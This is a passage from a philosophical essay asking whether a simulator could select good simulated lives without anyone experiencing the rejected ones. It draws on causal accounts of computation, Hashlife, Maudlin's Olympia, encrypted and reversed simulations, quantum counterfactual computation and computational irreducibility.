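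Tegmark could answer that a mathematical structure consists of relations, whatever labels we attach to its parts. That deals with the labels, but the simulator's list still isn't a collection of lives. It contains every string, lawful or not, so it doesn't single out the relation that makes 100 follow 011. That relation comes in only when the computer starts checking, so Yudkowsky's question about the marking remains.

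### Causal and merely logical universes

Yudkowsky distinguishes causal universes from merely logical ones. In a causal universe, one can start from known states and compute everything else in order, with causes before effects. A merely logical universe, such as the Time-Turner world, has rules and at least one history that satisfies them, but there may be no order in which to compute it. There seem to be vastly more logical universes than causal ones, yet we appear to live in a causal one. Yudkowsky takes this as a hint that only causal universes can be real, or that consciousness requires "computing an agent made of causes and effects".

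He is careful not to rely on it. Someone who assumed that reality must be a finite network of separate causes would have ruled out modern physics, in which space is continuous. And someone who gave merely logical universes a probability of exactly zero couldn't change their mind even if they found a working Time-Turner.

We might be in a causal universe for other reasons. A commenter suggests that simpler universes may count for more, and that causal universes are much easier to compute, so we should expect to be in one even if non-causal ones are real. Intelligence is also more likely to evolve where the past is a useful guide to the future.

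The novelist Greg Egan uses a similar argument in *The Dust Theory* against an idea from his own novel *Permutation City*. According to this idea, a mind exists wherever the right states exist, however scattered they are, because causality is only correlation between states. Egan hasn't heard a convincing purely logical refutation, but he doesn't take the idea very seriously, because our universe is far more orderly than it needs to be to contain observers. If every arrangement containing observers were real, those in which the observers were surrounded by chaos would outnumber the orderly ones by billions to one.

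Of the 4,096 strings for the eight-state mind, 4,088 break the rule somewhere, and the proportion rises as histories get longer. If every listed string had inhabitants, nearly all of them would see the laws of nature fail. We don't, which is evidence against the view that all the strings are inhabited. But it isn't evidence either way on whether the strings marked 1 have inhabitants, because those all follow the rule throughout.

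Yudkowsky's hint is harder to apply to outcome selection than it seems, because "causal" is ambiguous. The Time-Turner world's laws don't allow anyone to compute it forwards, and nobody did. The eight-state mind could have been computed forwards, but nobody did that either. If "causal" describes the laws, the mind's bad lives are as causal as ours, and the hint gives no reason to think that searching through them is safe. If it describes what the computer did, the hint does give a reason to think so. The remark about computing an agent fits the second reading better.

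One commenter objects that the search is causal too, since it is an ordinary computation in which the chosen history depends on the whole set of candidates. That is true, but an agent's later states have to depend on its earlier ones. In the string 010 011 100 101, the third state is there because the computer was counting through all the numbers, not because the second state caused it.

Another commenter asks whether denying experience to the people in these histories would make them zombies, given that they talk about their experiences exactly as we do. The worry is that if experience plays no part in what people say about it, our own reports of it are worthless. But our words have causes, presumably including our experience. In a listed history, nothing in a person's past causes their words. The words appear because the computer reached a number that decodes to a history containing them,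 and checking that number against the laws doesn't give the words a cause in the person's past.

### The cost of searching

The 48-bit search is practical. If a 2 GHz processor could check one history per clock cycle, which is optimistic, the search would take about 39 hours. With a fourth tick it would take 292 years, because each extra tick adds 16 bits and multiplies the number of histories by 65,536. At 19 ticks there would be more histories than atoms in the observable universe.

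If a state has b bits and a life lasts T ticks, there are 2^(bT) strings to search. Only 2^b of them are lawful, and running all of those takes 2^b × (T − 1) steps. Each extra tick multiplies the number of strings by 2^b but adds only 2^b steps to the running. Discarding painful strings first helps a little, but if half of all states are painless, the number left is 2^((b − 1)T), which still grows exponentially with the length of the life. For the eight-state mind and a life of ten ticks, there are about a billion strings. About a million are painless, and only 2 of those are also lawful. Running all 8 lives would take 72 steps.

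Finney mentions universes that a computer builds by trial and error, going back and forth to adjust small patches of space and time until everything is consistent. This method might need far fewer attempts than listing every string. But the computer would choose what goes in each patch by looking at the neighboring patches, so the states would again depend on one another, although not in the order in which the inhabitants would remember them.

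The most obvious way to make the search manageable is for the computer to build histories one tick at a time, instead of writing them out whole, and drop each one as soon as it breaks the rule. After 010, only 011 would survive, and the computer would never write out the millions of longer strings that begin 010 000. But each surviving state would then depend on the one before it, and a different starting state would lead to different survivors. The written-out strings lacked this dependence, so the shorter search is a run in which the computer guesses each state before working it out.

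## Shortcuts, reversed runs and quantum computers

A simulator who can't avoid computing a life might still be able to compute it in such a strange way that nobody experiences it. Whether this can work depends on what it takes for a physical process to implement a computation.

The most permissive account requires only that the process go through states that we can match, in order, with the states of the computation. This makes computations far too easy to find. Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, builds on an argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam to claim that, over a finite time, every open physical system goes through the trace of a given program running on a given input. A warming rock would then live the eight-state mind's life 010 011 100 101 whenever it went through four different states, if we labelled those states to match. Bishop concludes that functional organisation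 can never explain feelings.

Chalmers and others answer that a trace isn't enough. On a counterfactual account, the process must also be one that would have gone through the right other states if it had started differently, and nothing about the rock ensures that. On a causal account, each state must cause the next. All of these accounts count an ordinary run of a life as genuine, but they differ on cases where a computer reaches its verdict by an unusual route.

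### Jumping over the steps

Hashlife is a program for Conway's Game of Life that often gets from one state to a much later one without computing what happens in between. Nothing in the Game of Life spreads faster than one cell per tick, so an 8-by-8 square determines what its central 4-by-4 square will look like two ticks later. Hashlife computes the result once, stores it, and looks it up if the same 8-by-8 square appears again. It then builds 16-by-16 squares out of the smaller ones and jumps four ticks, and so on. The program is slow while its table fills up and then speeds up exponentially.

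In *Does a Simulation Really Need to Be Run?*, Regehr argues that creatures living in the grid couldn't feel the difference, because the rules of their universe stay the same. But if the simulator can prove that a universe will end in a known final state, a program could replace the first state with the last in a single step. Regehr thinks this differs from Hashlife only in degree. One commenter replies that Hashlife never really simulated the Game of Life, since it skips steps, and that jumping straight to the end gives us no information about what happened in between.

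Our simulator needs information about what happened on the way, so the jumps have to include it. This is easy for the eight-state mind. For each state, the computer records which state the mind will be in two ticks later and whether it will have been in pain by then. Looking up two of these entries in a row gives the same facts for four ticks, and ten doublings, starting from one tick, give them for 1,024. That takes 80 entries, whereas running all eight lives would take 8,192 steps. Most of those steps repeat the same painful loop of four states, and the computer works out each step of the loop only once.

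This shortcut can skip thousands of ticks of pain because a mind with eight states has to keep repeating itself. A brain never returns to exactly the same state. Small patches of it might, and Hashlife would save computation on those, but it would still have to compute the overall course of each new pain. Its table contains only pain that it has already computed. If 50 candidates spent an identical hour in agony, Hashlife could compute the hour once instead of 50 times. The states in the other 49 hours would never occur, so nobody would live through those hours, unless we also accept that there are people in rocks.

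One possible flaw Regehr lists in his own argument is that we may need compilers that treat self-awareness as a real effect of a program and so don't optimize it away. Our simulator would want a compiler like that for the kept lives and an ordinary one for the trials.

### Stored answers

The extreme version of Hashlife's table would contain every possible entry. Aaronson (2014), in *Could a Quantum Computer Have Subjective Experience?*, describes a database, much larger than the observable universe, that lists how a certain brain would respond to every possible sequence of stimuli. He asks whether the database would bring about that person's consciousness and, if so, whether someone would have to consult it for that to happen.

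A commenter asks how a lookup table could answer the question "what was the last thing I said?" Aaronson replies that you look up the whole conversation so far, not just the latest question, which is why the table is so big. Even if the brain could receive only one of two possible stimuli each second, the table would need 2^60 entries, about a billion billion, to cover the sixtieth second.

The same commenter points out that somebody must have filled in the table, and thinks that talking to it is talking to that person through stored replies. Aaronson isn't satisfied with this. He imagines an AI that taught itself everything it knows and copied itself into a table before the original was destroyed, and asks whether the intelligence is gone.

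The commenter's point matters more for outcome selection. The simulator needs only a list of 1,000 passes and fails, not a table of conversations. Reading the list hurts nobody, but whoever made it had to run the trials, unless there is some other way to find out how the lives go. Making Aaronson's table would be much worse, because its maker has to work out the brain's response to every possible sequence of stimuli. Building it to spare a person one bad life would therefore mean first computing nearly every bad life that person could have had.

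### The djinn's calculation

The djinn in Aguirre's *A Simulacrum of Revenge* has a shortcut that needs neither repetition nor a table. It describes its victim by a quantum state, which one can write as a sum of states of definite energy. As time passes, each term in the sum simply rotates at its own steady rate:

state at time t = c₁ e^(−iE₁t/ħ) |1⟩ + c₂ e^(−iE₂t/ħ) |2⟩ + …

Here |1⟩ and |2⟩ are the energy states, E₁ and E₂ are their energies, ħ is a constant of nature, and c₁ and c₂ are complex numbers that depend on the victim's starting state. Once the djinn knows these, it can calculate the victim's state fifty years from now as easily as one second from now.

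The hard part is finding the energies, which requires diagonalizing a matrix. For just 300 particles with two states each, the matrix has 2^300 rows, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. The djinn can do this because it has infinite computing power, but it soon becomes unsure when the human suffers, and how much. If it computes only one moment in ten, does the human suffer a tenth as much? If it computes a single moment at which the human remembers suffering, does that count? Perhaps the suffering begins when the djinn finishes diagonalizing the matrix, or a step or two before that. But diagonalizing only changes how the state is described, so perhaps the suffering began when the djinn chose the state and the laws. The djinn then imagines a slightly different state, in which the human is blissfully happy, and is horrified to think that it may have created that happiness by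 imagining it.

We can at least rule out the diagonalization. The energies depend on the laws, so as long as the torture is part of the starting state, the same diagonalization works for a tortured human and a happy one. Only the numbers c₁, c₂ and so on differ.

The moments the djinn computes are harder to dismiss, because together they could make a perfect film of the torture. But the djinn calculates each moment separately from the formula, so the moments don't depend on one another, just as the states in a written-out history don't. The causal account therefore implies that nobody experiences the torture. So does the counterfactual account, if it requires the states to depend on each other and not just on the starting point. If so, a simulator with the djinn's powers could select lives without making anyone suffer. Anyone who thinks that replaying a recording of a brain is enough for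 experience will disagree.

### Machinery that never moves

The counterfactual account also has a problem. In *Computation and Consciousness*, Maudlin (1989) imagines a clockwork computer called Klara, whose memory is a row of water troughs, with a full trough standing for 1 and an empty one for 0. Klara runs a program that, according to the computational theory of mind, produces a toothache. Someone records everything Klara does to the troughs during the toothache, rearranges them in the order Klara visits them, and builds an arm that travels along the row once, filling and emptying them in the same way. The arm does this regardless of what the troughs contain, so it isn't computing in any meaningful sense, and even a computationalist would say that it has no toothache.

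Maudlin then fits each trough with a float. If a trough held the wrong amount of water when the arm arrived, the float would pull a chain and release a copy of Klara whose gears had been jammed at that point in the program. The copy would take over from the arm. The whole machine, which Maudlin calls Olympia, would therefore respond correctly to any contents of the troughs. It is running Klara's program, so the computationalist has to say that it has a toothache. But in the actual run the floats and the copies of Klara stay still, and only the arm moves along the troughs, as it did before.

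Maudlin makes this worse by hanging a thin piece of metal between the gears of each copy, touching nothing. If a float released the copy, its gears would hit the metal and jam again, so Olympia would no longer respond correctly to other inputs. The toothache should then vanish on the computational theory, although nothing that happens in the run has changed. It should also stop if the chains slowly rusted, at the moment they became too weak to release anything.

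Maudlin argues that three claims can't all be true: running the right program is enough for a conscious state, a system that performs no significant computation can't be conscious, and two systems with the same physical activity over some period have the same experiences during it. He keeps the third. Suppose researchers record every neuron in someone's brain twice and find exactly the same firing, but between the recordings somebody cut a connection that played no part either time. It would be bizarre to conclude that the person was conscious only the first time.

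The main reply is that Olympia doesn't compute. *The Causal History of Computational Activity* (1991) argues that in a real computation the input must be an active cause of what the machine does, and the water in Olympia's troughs isn't. Hardcastle, in *Conscious Computations*, also thinks computational theories survive, and says Maudlin misunderstands how an algorithm differs from the actual computations. On a mailing list, Brent Meeker objects that the argument needs a classical world, because in a quantum world the things that might have happened always happen with some probability. That seems too little to produce a toothache, and there is also some tiny probability that a released copy of Klara would get past the piece of metal.

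The first reply seems right to me-independent of how one feels about clockwork, but it gives Maudlin much of what he wanted.

It makes experience depend on what causes what while the machine runs, not just on which program the machine satisfies. Maudlin accepts that a silicon brain, or even one made of water pipes, might be conscious.

Olympia can't help a simulator select lives, because setting up the arm requires first running Klara and recording what she did. But the dispute suggests a way to sort the methods. If the causal account is right, a method protects people only if it leaves out the causal steps of their lives, and disguising or erasing those steps isn't enough.

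### Encrypted lives

Encryption is the clearest case of disguise. In 2009 the cryptographer Craig Gentry found a way to perform any computation on encrypted data without decrypting it. A toy version uses a secret key, say 101, and encrypts a bit by adding a small even number and a multiple of the key. A 1 might become 1 + 2 + 707 = 710, and a 0 might become 0 + 4 + 404 = 408. Someone with the key divides by 101 and checks whether the remainder is odd (a 1) or even (a 0).

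Someone without the key can still calculate with these numbers. The sum of 710 and 408 is 1,118, which leaves a remainder of 7 and so decrypts to 1, the right answer for 1 + 0. Their product is 289,680, which leaves 12 and decrypts to 0, the right answer for 1 × 0. Additions and multiplications of bits can build any computation, including a simulated brain. The remainders grow with each operation and would eventually exceed 101 and spoil the answer. Gentry's breakthrough was a way to shrink them without using the key.

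Aaronson credits his former student Andy Drucker with the obvious next step, which is to encrypt a simulation of your brain and hide the only copy of the key in another galaxy. Everyone in our galaxy would see the computer turning one meaningless string into another, and the question is whether it would also be producing your consciousness.

The computer carries out every step. Each encrypted state of the brain causes the next, and a different first state would have led to later states that differed in the right way, so both the counterfactual and the causal account imply that someone lives this life. The key needed to find the brain in those numbers is short and was fixed before the life began. This answers the objection that we could also find a mind in a rock if we had a code, because the code for the rock has to contain the whole life. Losing the key also can't end the person's pain,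 since it changes nothing inside the computer.

Encrypting a trial therefore protects nobody, and it makes stopping early harder, because the bit that records whether the person is in pain is encrypted too. The simulator could get round this by having the program multiply every bit of the person's brain by 1 minus the pain bit. When the pain bit becomes 1, every bit of the brain becomes an encrypted zero. The computer would then run through decades of the simulated life with a blank brain, and its operators wouldn't know that the brain had been erased.

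### Computing a life and undoing it

Reversal seems to go further than disguise, because it leaves nothing of the life behind except the verdict. Ordinary computers constantly lose information. For example, if the eight-state mind is at 100, it could have come from 011 or 111. In 1973 the physicist Charles Bennett showed how to avoid such losses in any computation. The computer keeps every state as it goes, so its memory contains 010 011 100 101. It copies the verdict, "contains pain", to a separate place. Then it recomputes the last state from the one before and subtracts it, leaving a blank, and repeats this for the earlier states until only the starting state and the verdict remain.

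Aaronson asks what you would experience if somebody simulated your brain and then undid the simulation. Would you have the same thoughts a second time? Would the second experience differ because it ran backwards? Or would there be no experience at all, since running something forwards and then backwards is a convoluted way of doing nothing?

The last suggestion doesn't quite fit our simulator, who ends up with a verdict and so has done something. It is also hard to reconcile with the causal account. Until the computer starts running in reverse, it does what it would have done if the simulator had meant to keep the life, so in that respect undoing a life is no better than rolling it back. It could be worse, because the computer has to work out each state again to remove it. Running all eight lives of the eight-state mind for four ticks produces a painful state 17 times, and undoing them raises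 the total to 34.

Aaronson explores a view on which reversed lives would still be harmless. Perhaps a conscious system has to take part in the arrow of time, by constantly amplifying microscopic fluctuations into permanent, large-scale records. The underlying process is decoherence, in which information about a system leaks into its surroundings and the system's possible states can no longer interfere with one another. A machine that can perfectly undo a quantum simulation of your brain has to prevent any such leak, so on this view you wouldn't be conscious in it.

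An ordinary computer gives off heat, so it is irreversible enough, but Aaronson thinks it also fails to qualify as conscious, because it has a "clean digital abstraction layer". Someone could read the voltages in its transistors without damaging it, copy it, and predict everything it would do, ignoring the microscopic details. Nobody knows whether brains have such a layer. If they don't, this view implies that a trial on a digital computer harms nobody, whether or not it is reversed. But it also implies, as biological naturalism does, that nobody would enjoy the kept lives.

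Aaronson doesn't claim to believe this, and admits he has no convincing argument for it from first principles. He recommends it because it would solve so many puzzles at once. In the longer essay that develops the idea, *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (Aaronson 2013), he says he remains skeptical of it.

Aaronson also makes the moral argument that it isn't clear what it means to kill something you can restore from a backup, or to torture something you can "untorture" afterwards. For example, Schrödinger's cat is supposedly in a superposition of alive and dead. Demonstrating this would require such precise control over the cat that you could also turn the dead state back into the live one, and he doubts that we should call such a cat dead. The argument is persuasive about death, which we normally take to be permanent, but much less so about pain, which is bad while it lasts.

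One commenter finds it cowardly to say that torture is real only if there is evidence of it. Aaronson replies that he would need much more than a lack of evidence to deny the suffering. He would deny it only where any trace of it would contradict the laws of physics. If a supernova destroyed the Earth and nobody ever learned that we had existed, light travelling into space would still carry traces of what happened here, and our suffering would still have been real. The simulator's verdict that "this life contains pain" need not be a trace of suffering, because it is true of the starting state and the rules whether or not anyone runs them, and a lucky guesser could have written down the same bit.

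More strangely, whether someone is suffering now could depend on what happens later. Aaronson accepts that checking whether a process was truly irreversible might require looking billions of years ahead. A commenter imagines a machine whose escaping light either hits a mirror or flies off into space, depending on a radioactive decay. If the light returns, the machine can still undo everything. Is the machine conscious only if the light never returns? Similarly, a power failure halfway through a reversible trial could mean that the simulated person had really suffered during the previous forty years.

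As with the pain switch, an unconscious simulation would still insist that it was conscious. Aaronson answers that we could show it was wrong by running a second copy and watching it give exactly the same replies. But it isn't obvious that being predictable would stop a simulation from feeling pain. If scientists learned to copy human brains, nobody would conclude that past toothaches had been painless, and Aaronson says he would give up his view instead. A simulated person who could think about the question would presumably want us to give up the view in their case too.

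### Asking without running

A quantum computer might determine whether a simulated life would pass selection while probably never running it. The idea comes from a thought experiment, associated with the physicist Lev Vaidman, about checking whether a package contains a bomb without setting it off. A commenter on Aaronson's talk suggests using it to find out whether an action would have unpleasant results without simulating the people who would suffer from them, which is very close to outcome selection.

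The computer could have a switch that is off, on, or in a superposition of both. Each possibility has an amplitude, a number whose square gives its probability. The switch starts at off, and turning it by 90 degrees would put it fully on. In each of 1,000 rounds, the simulator turns it by 0.09 degrees. If the switch is on, the computer runs the life, raises a flag if the life is bad, and undoes everything else. The simulator then checks the flag.

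If the life is good, the flag never goes up and nothing reveals whether the computer ran, so the small turns add up. After 1,000 rounds the switch is fully on. If the life is bad, the flag shows whether the computer ran. The simulator will almost certainly find the flag down, but finding it down resets the switch to off, so the turns never add up. After 1,000 rounds the switch is still off, and the simulator knows the life is bad. The chance that the computer ran the life is about 0.0000025 per round, or 0.25% in total. With 10,000 rounds, the total would be 0.025%.

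Graeme Mitchison and Richard Jozsa named this counterfactual computation, and in 2001 they proved a limit on it. Any method has some probability of revealing that a good life is good without running it, and some probability of revealing that a bad life is bad without running it. These two probabilities cannot add up to more than 1. For the method above, they are 0 for good lives and 0.9975 for bad ones.

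That limit is unusually favorable for our simulator, who doesn't mind running good lives. In the batch of 200 good lives worth +50 each and 800 bad lives worth −30 each, the expected suffering is 800 × 30 × 0.0025, or about 60, so the total would be about +9,940, compared with −14,000 from running everyone.

Whether the method is harmless depends on what "good" means. When a life passes the test, the computer runs it with a growing amplitude, and the probabilities over the 1,000 rounds add up to about 500 complete runs. This is harmless if every moment of the life is pleasant. But Anna, whose life had a good total despite a terrible middle age, would pass a test based on totals, and the computer would run her middle age the equivalent of about 500 times. She would be safe only if computations that the machine undoes don't count.

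The 0.25% means something different on the many-worlds view, in which every possible result of a quantum measurement happens, each in its own branch of reality. The squared amplitude then gives the branch's weight, or measure, instead of the chance that it is the only one. A bad life therefore does happen, in 1,000 branches of very low weight, one for each round. Aaronson asks who is supposed to decide how much weight is acceptable, and whether it would still be wrong to run the test at a weight of one in a billion if 10 billion people would suffer. He also asks what follows if only a branch's existence matters, and not its weight. In that case, 1,000 rounds are about 1,000 times worse than running everyone once, and the batch comes to −14 million.

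Ignoring weight consistently is difficult because physicists can write the same quantum state as one term or as the sum of many, depending on which quantities they use to describe it. There may therefore be no definite number of branches to count, although the total weight is 1 in every description.

### Throwing away the bad results

A simpler quantum procedure is to put all 1,000 starting states into a superposition, compute all the lives at once, and measure whether the result is a good life. If it isn't, the simulator discards it and tries again. With 200 good lives in 1,000, this takes five attempts on average, which is no better than picking lives at random.

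On the many-worlds view, throwing away bad results doesn't remove the bad lives. When the simulator measures a good life, other versions of the simulator, with 80% of the weight, measure bad ones. Throwing away those results prevents what would have come next in those branches, but the computer has already simulated the bad lives. Even if the simulator rigged the laboratory to explode after every bad result, so that every surviving version saw only good lives, the bad ones would still have happened.

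Quantum algorithms can do better by making amplitudes cancel. Grover's search algorithm, which Aaronson describes as closely related to the bomb test, would start by giving each of the 1,000 lives the same amplitude, 1 in suitable units. The computer runs all the lives in superposition, changes the amplitudes of the 200 good ones to −1, and undoes the runs. The average amplitude is now (800 − 200)/1,000 = 0.6. The computer then replaces each amplitude with twice the average minus itself, so each good life gets 1.2 + 1 = 2.2 and each bad one gets 1.2 − 1 = 0.2. Squaring these gives the good lives a combined weight of 200 × 4.84 = 968 and the bad ones 800 × 0.04 = 32. One round therefore raises the chance of picking a good life from 20% to 96.8%.

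Here the amplitudes of the bad lives have mostly cancelled out, so those lives aren't in another branch. But the computer had to run every life before it could change the right signs, and 80% of the weight was on bad ones. If undone computations count, the simulator has caused most of a bad life to find one good one, which is still fewer than the four bad lives that trial and error goes through.

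The physicist David Deutsch raises the problem of weight with a thought experiment in his book *The Beginning of Infinity*. Suppose a quantum randomizer sets every bit in a powerful computer's memory to 0 or 1. On the many-worlds view, every possible program now exists in some branch, including people in every possible state of suffering. Deutsch asks whether switching the computer on would be the worst crime in history, merely inadvisable because those branches have so little weight, or perfectly innocent.

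If weight matters, running this computer is nearly harmless. A program that needs a million particular bits has a weight of 1 in 2^1,000,000, a number with over 300,000 digits, and a program for a suffering person would presumably need many more bits. If only existence matters, running the computer seems seriously wrong, but leaving its memory full of zeros wouldn't be safe either, because stray quantum events can flip any combination of bits and every program would still turn up in some branch. Running any computer would then be equally wrong, so this view gives no reason to leave this one off in particular.

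Many-worlds also causes trouble after selection. A simulator may choose a life because it goes well, only for the person to branch into versions who make disastrous decisions. Egan's story *Singleton* (2002) features a device, the "Qusp", that deals with part of this problem. Finney (2002) explains in *Morality and Many Worlds* that the Qusp is a quantum computer that runs a mind without letting it split when it makes a decision. It shields the mind from its surroundings until the mind has finished deciding. A robot with a Qusp who picks a number from 1 to 12 will pick the same one in every branch, but if she throws a pair of dice, she will still split into versions who see each possible result.

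A simulator could give the kept people minds like this and keep randomness out of their world. Each life would then have only one possible course, the one that passed the test. But a Qusp works by preventing the leaks of information that consciousness requires, on Aaronson's view. If that view is right, these people wouldn't experience their good lives.

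## Forecasting a life without running it

A simulator who encrypts a life, or undoes it afterwards, has still computed it. Someone who could find out how a life goes without computing it wouldn't need to do either. The argument against selection assumes that nobody can do this for a mind as rich as a human one. The theory of computation proves only a much weaker claim, although it seems to support this assumption.

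### What the theorems rule out

No test can correctly determine, for every program, whether anyone in it ever feels pain. Imagine a simulated man who sits next to a computer and feels no pain unless the computer finishes its task, in which case he gets a toothache. A perfect test for pain would also determine whether the computer finishes. Since we could put any program on that computer, we would have a general method for determining which programs finish, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no such method exists. Rice's theorem extends this result to every property of what programs do, except those that all programs have or that none has.

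But Rice's theorem is about programs that may run forever. If the man lives for at most eighty years, running the program for eighty simulated years and checking what happens is a perfect test. That doesn't help a simulator who wants to avoid running the program, but it means Rice's theorem isn't the obstacle. The theorem also allows tests that are sometimes inconclusive, or that reject some harmless programs so that they never pass a harmful one.

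The time hierarchy theorem, proved by Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns in 1965, applies to computations of limited length. Roughly, it means that a computer with enough extra time can solve problems it couldn't solve before, so some problems have no fast solution. Lloyd (2013), in *A Turing test for free will*, applies their method to decisions. Suppose everyone has a minute to answer yes or no, and a program can always predict the answer in less than a minute. A contrarian could use the program to predict her own answer and then give the opposite, so the program would be wrong about her. So any program that is right about everybody must sometimes take longer than the decision itself.

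Lloyd concludes that predicting our decisions takes, on average, at least as much computation as making them. The proof doesn't support "on average", because it constructs only one kind of person who defeats the predictor. She does it by running the predictor on herself, which few simulated people could do. Lloyd also points out that some decisions remain predictable, although no general method can identify them in advance.

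Theorems of this kind are about methods that have to work for many different cases, so they cannot show that one particular life is hard to forecast. For any life of fixed length, a very short program that prints either "pass" or "fail" gives the right verdict, though the simulator still has to find out which of the two it is.

### Processes without shortcuts

Computational irreducibility is a more direct reason to think forecasting is impossible. A system is irreducible if no method of predicting its behavior is much shorter than going through the steps. In *A New Kind of Science*, the physicist Stephen Wolfram contrasts such systems with the orbit of an idealized planet, where a formula gives the position in a million years as easily as the position tomorrow. Wolfram thinks practically every system whose behavior isn't obviously simple is irreducible, and he strongly suspects that this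 includes our brains.

This is a conjecture. Wolfram derives it from his principle that almost all processes that aren't obviously simple perform equally sophisticated computations, but that principle is also unproven. Proofs are hard to find even for very simple systems. Rule 30 updates a row of black and white cells, and each cell's next color depends only on its own color and those of its two neighbors. If the first row has a single black cell and each new row is drawn below the last, the column below that cell looks random. In *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes* (2019), Wolfram, who had known the rule for nearly forty years, offered $30,000 for the answers to three questions about this column. One was whether finding its nth cell takes work at least proportional to n.

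*Computational Irreducibility as the Foundation of Agency* (2025) contains a theorem that irreducible systems have no significant shortcut, but this follows from how the paper defines irreducibility. The theorem doesn't show which systems meet that definition. The paper also claims that living things must meet it if they use several interacting codes, such as the genetic code. Even if that is true, the definition concerns predicting a system's entire state, while the simulator only wants to predict a pass or a fail.

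Irreducibility concerns how much work a prediction takes, which isn't quite what matters here either. If a forecast took as long as the life but used completely different steps, the simulator would lose time but nobody would suffer.

Krumm and Müller (2021), in *Computational irreducibility and compatibilism*, describe a more relevant property, which they call computational sourcehood. They imagine a cook named John, who chooses from thousands of possible breakfasts every morning. One night, scientists scan him and his apartment, put the data and a powerful computer in a safe, and let the computer work out what he will make. In the morning John remembers his late Canadian wife and makes an omelette with cranberries and maple syrup, and the computer gives the same answer. Krumm and Müller argue that what matters is whether the computer had to reproduce John's thoughts about his wife to get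 that answer, not whether it finished before or after breakfast.

If the computer in the safe couldn't predict John's choice without an image of his thoughts and feelings, they think, John can still regard those thoughts and feelings as the source of his choice. But this would be a problem for our simulator, since any method that correctly predicted a man's grief would contain an image of the grief.

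Krumm and Müller conjecture that most programs are like John. A computer that can reproduce the outputs of every program would then have to go through an image of each program's steps, except in some special cases. They couldn't settle the conjecture, but the simplest version, which allows no exceptions, is false. Their counterexample is a program that calculates an enormous prime number and then stops without printing anything. A computer that recognizes this program can skip the calculation and stop immediately. Some lives might also contain steps that a forecaster can skip. A man with a sunny temperament who lives in a safe town may pass the simulator's test whatever he has for breakfast, so a forecaster could ignore those decisions.

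It is also difficult to define what counts as an image of a program's steps. Krumm and Müller describe a computer that goes through all of the original steps but encrypts almost everything it simulates, so no simple procedure could read those steps from its memory.

### Predicting only the large features

*Mastering Uncertainty* (2025) calls Wolfram's idea misleading, because unpredictability depends on the level of description. Nobody can follow every air molecule in a room, but the pressure, volume and temperature of the air obey a simple law. Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, looked for similar laws in the 256 "elementary" cellular automata, the family that includes rule 30.

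Israeli and Goldenfeld divided the row of cells into blocks of equal length and replaced each block with a single symbol, which discards some of the detail. Then they looked for another automaton that, run on these symbols, would always give exactly the same result as running the original and then replacing the blocks. They succeeded with 240 of the 256 rules. *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, a longer paper on the same project, lists the 16 failures as rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and their mirror images and color reversals. Israeli and Goldenfeld suspect that they failed with these only because they lacked the computing power.

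Two of the rules are worth writing out, with 1 for black and 0 for white:

| Three neighboring cells now | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle cell next, under rule 146 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Middle cell next, under rule 110 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Rule 146 produces patterns that look random, and it may be irreducible. Israeli and Goldenfeld replaced each block of three cells with a single cell, which was black if all three were black and white otherwise. The new cells follow a very simple rule, in which a cell is black only if it and both its neighbors were black on the previous step.

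This works because, in the table for rule 146, only 111, 100 and 001 produce a 1. Three 1s in a row require three of these patterns to overlap, which is possible only if all three are 111. They therefore come only from five 1s in a row at the previous step, which come only from seven at the step before that, and so on. Three 1s in a row at step 1,000 require 2,003 in a row at the start.

Suppose three 1s in a row meant somebody was in agony. The simulator could tell exactly how long the agony would last by measuring the longest run of 1s in the starting row, without computing any steps. If that run were shorter than five, there would be no agony after the starting row, though the rest of the pattern would be as hard to predict as ever.

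There is less evidence about rules that are definitely irreducible. Rule 110 is the only elementary rule that Israeli and Goldenfeld knew to be irreducible, because it can carry out any computation that a computer can. They found only a trivial predictable coarse version of it. Rule 110 never produces the sequence 01010, so if we replace that block with a 1 and all other five-cell blocks with a 0, the new row contains only 0s from the first step onwards. They had more success with an automaton designed by Albert and Culik, which has 14 possible states per cell and can also carry out any computation. Its designers left part of its rule open, and when Israeli and Goldenfeld filled in that part suitably, they found a coarse version with four symbols that never change. These symbols represent three kinds of lasting structure in the original, but nothing more complicated.

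This doesn't show that lives are usually predictable. The automata often allowed several coarse descriptions, but the researchers had to choose from the ones that worked. Someone who wanted to know the color of cell 500 under rule 146 would get little help from the runs of black cells. The simulator doesn't choose which brain processes are painful, so it could forecast pain only if pain happened to be one of the predictable features.

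Israeli and Goldenfeld also found evidence that almost every automaton has some coarse description if the blocks are large enough, but a very large-scale description might be accurate about a town and reveal nothing about any one person in it. However, they required a perfect match at every step, while the simulator might accept a forecast that is usually right.

### Odds and rough models

The easiest forecast is statistical. Suppose records show that 80% of people with a certain temperament and a certain kind of family have good lives. If good lives are worth +50 and bad ones −30, as before, 100 people of this kind will have lives worth 80 × 50 − 20 × 30 = +3,400 in total. The simulator doesn't have to run any of these lives in advance, but it can't tell from the statistics which 20 people will have bad ones. It has improved the odds, as a fertility clinic does, without selecting anyone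 by how their life turns out.

The simulator also needs a source for the records. If they describe real people from the past, making the forecast adds no suffering. But the simulator may have to run lives to create the records. In the batch with 200 good lives and 800 bad ones, the average life was worth −14, so 500 trial lives would have a total value of −7,000. The simulator would then have to create 206 people of the favorable kind to make up for them, assuming that good lives can make up for bad ones at all.

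A rough model of one person can use more information. It might represent a woman by twenty numbers, for things like her health, income and friendships, and update them once a year. Hardly anyone would think that anyone experiences these updates, although with enough added detail the model might become a person.

Even a fallible model could be better than stopping lives early. Suppose it correctly classifies 95% of the good lives and 95% of the bad ones. Out of the same 1,000 candidates, 190 good lives and 40 bad ones would pass, for a total of 190 × 50 − 40 × 30 = +8,300, compared with +4,000 from stopping every bad life a quarter of the way through. The rejected people would never exist, but 40 of the 230 people who did exist, about one in six, would have bad lives.

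It isn't clear that a rough model could be this accurate. The pressure of a gas is predictable because it is an average over a huge number of molecules, none of which matters much. Some aspects of a life are predictable for a similar reason. A cheerful temperament or a chronic illness affects thousands of days, and the small accidents of those days mostly cancel out. But whether a woman becomes a widow at forty may depend on whether her husband crossed the road before or after a truck passed, and her twenty numbers don't include that information.

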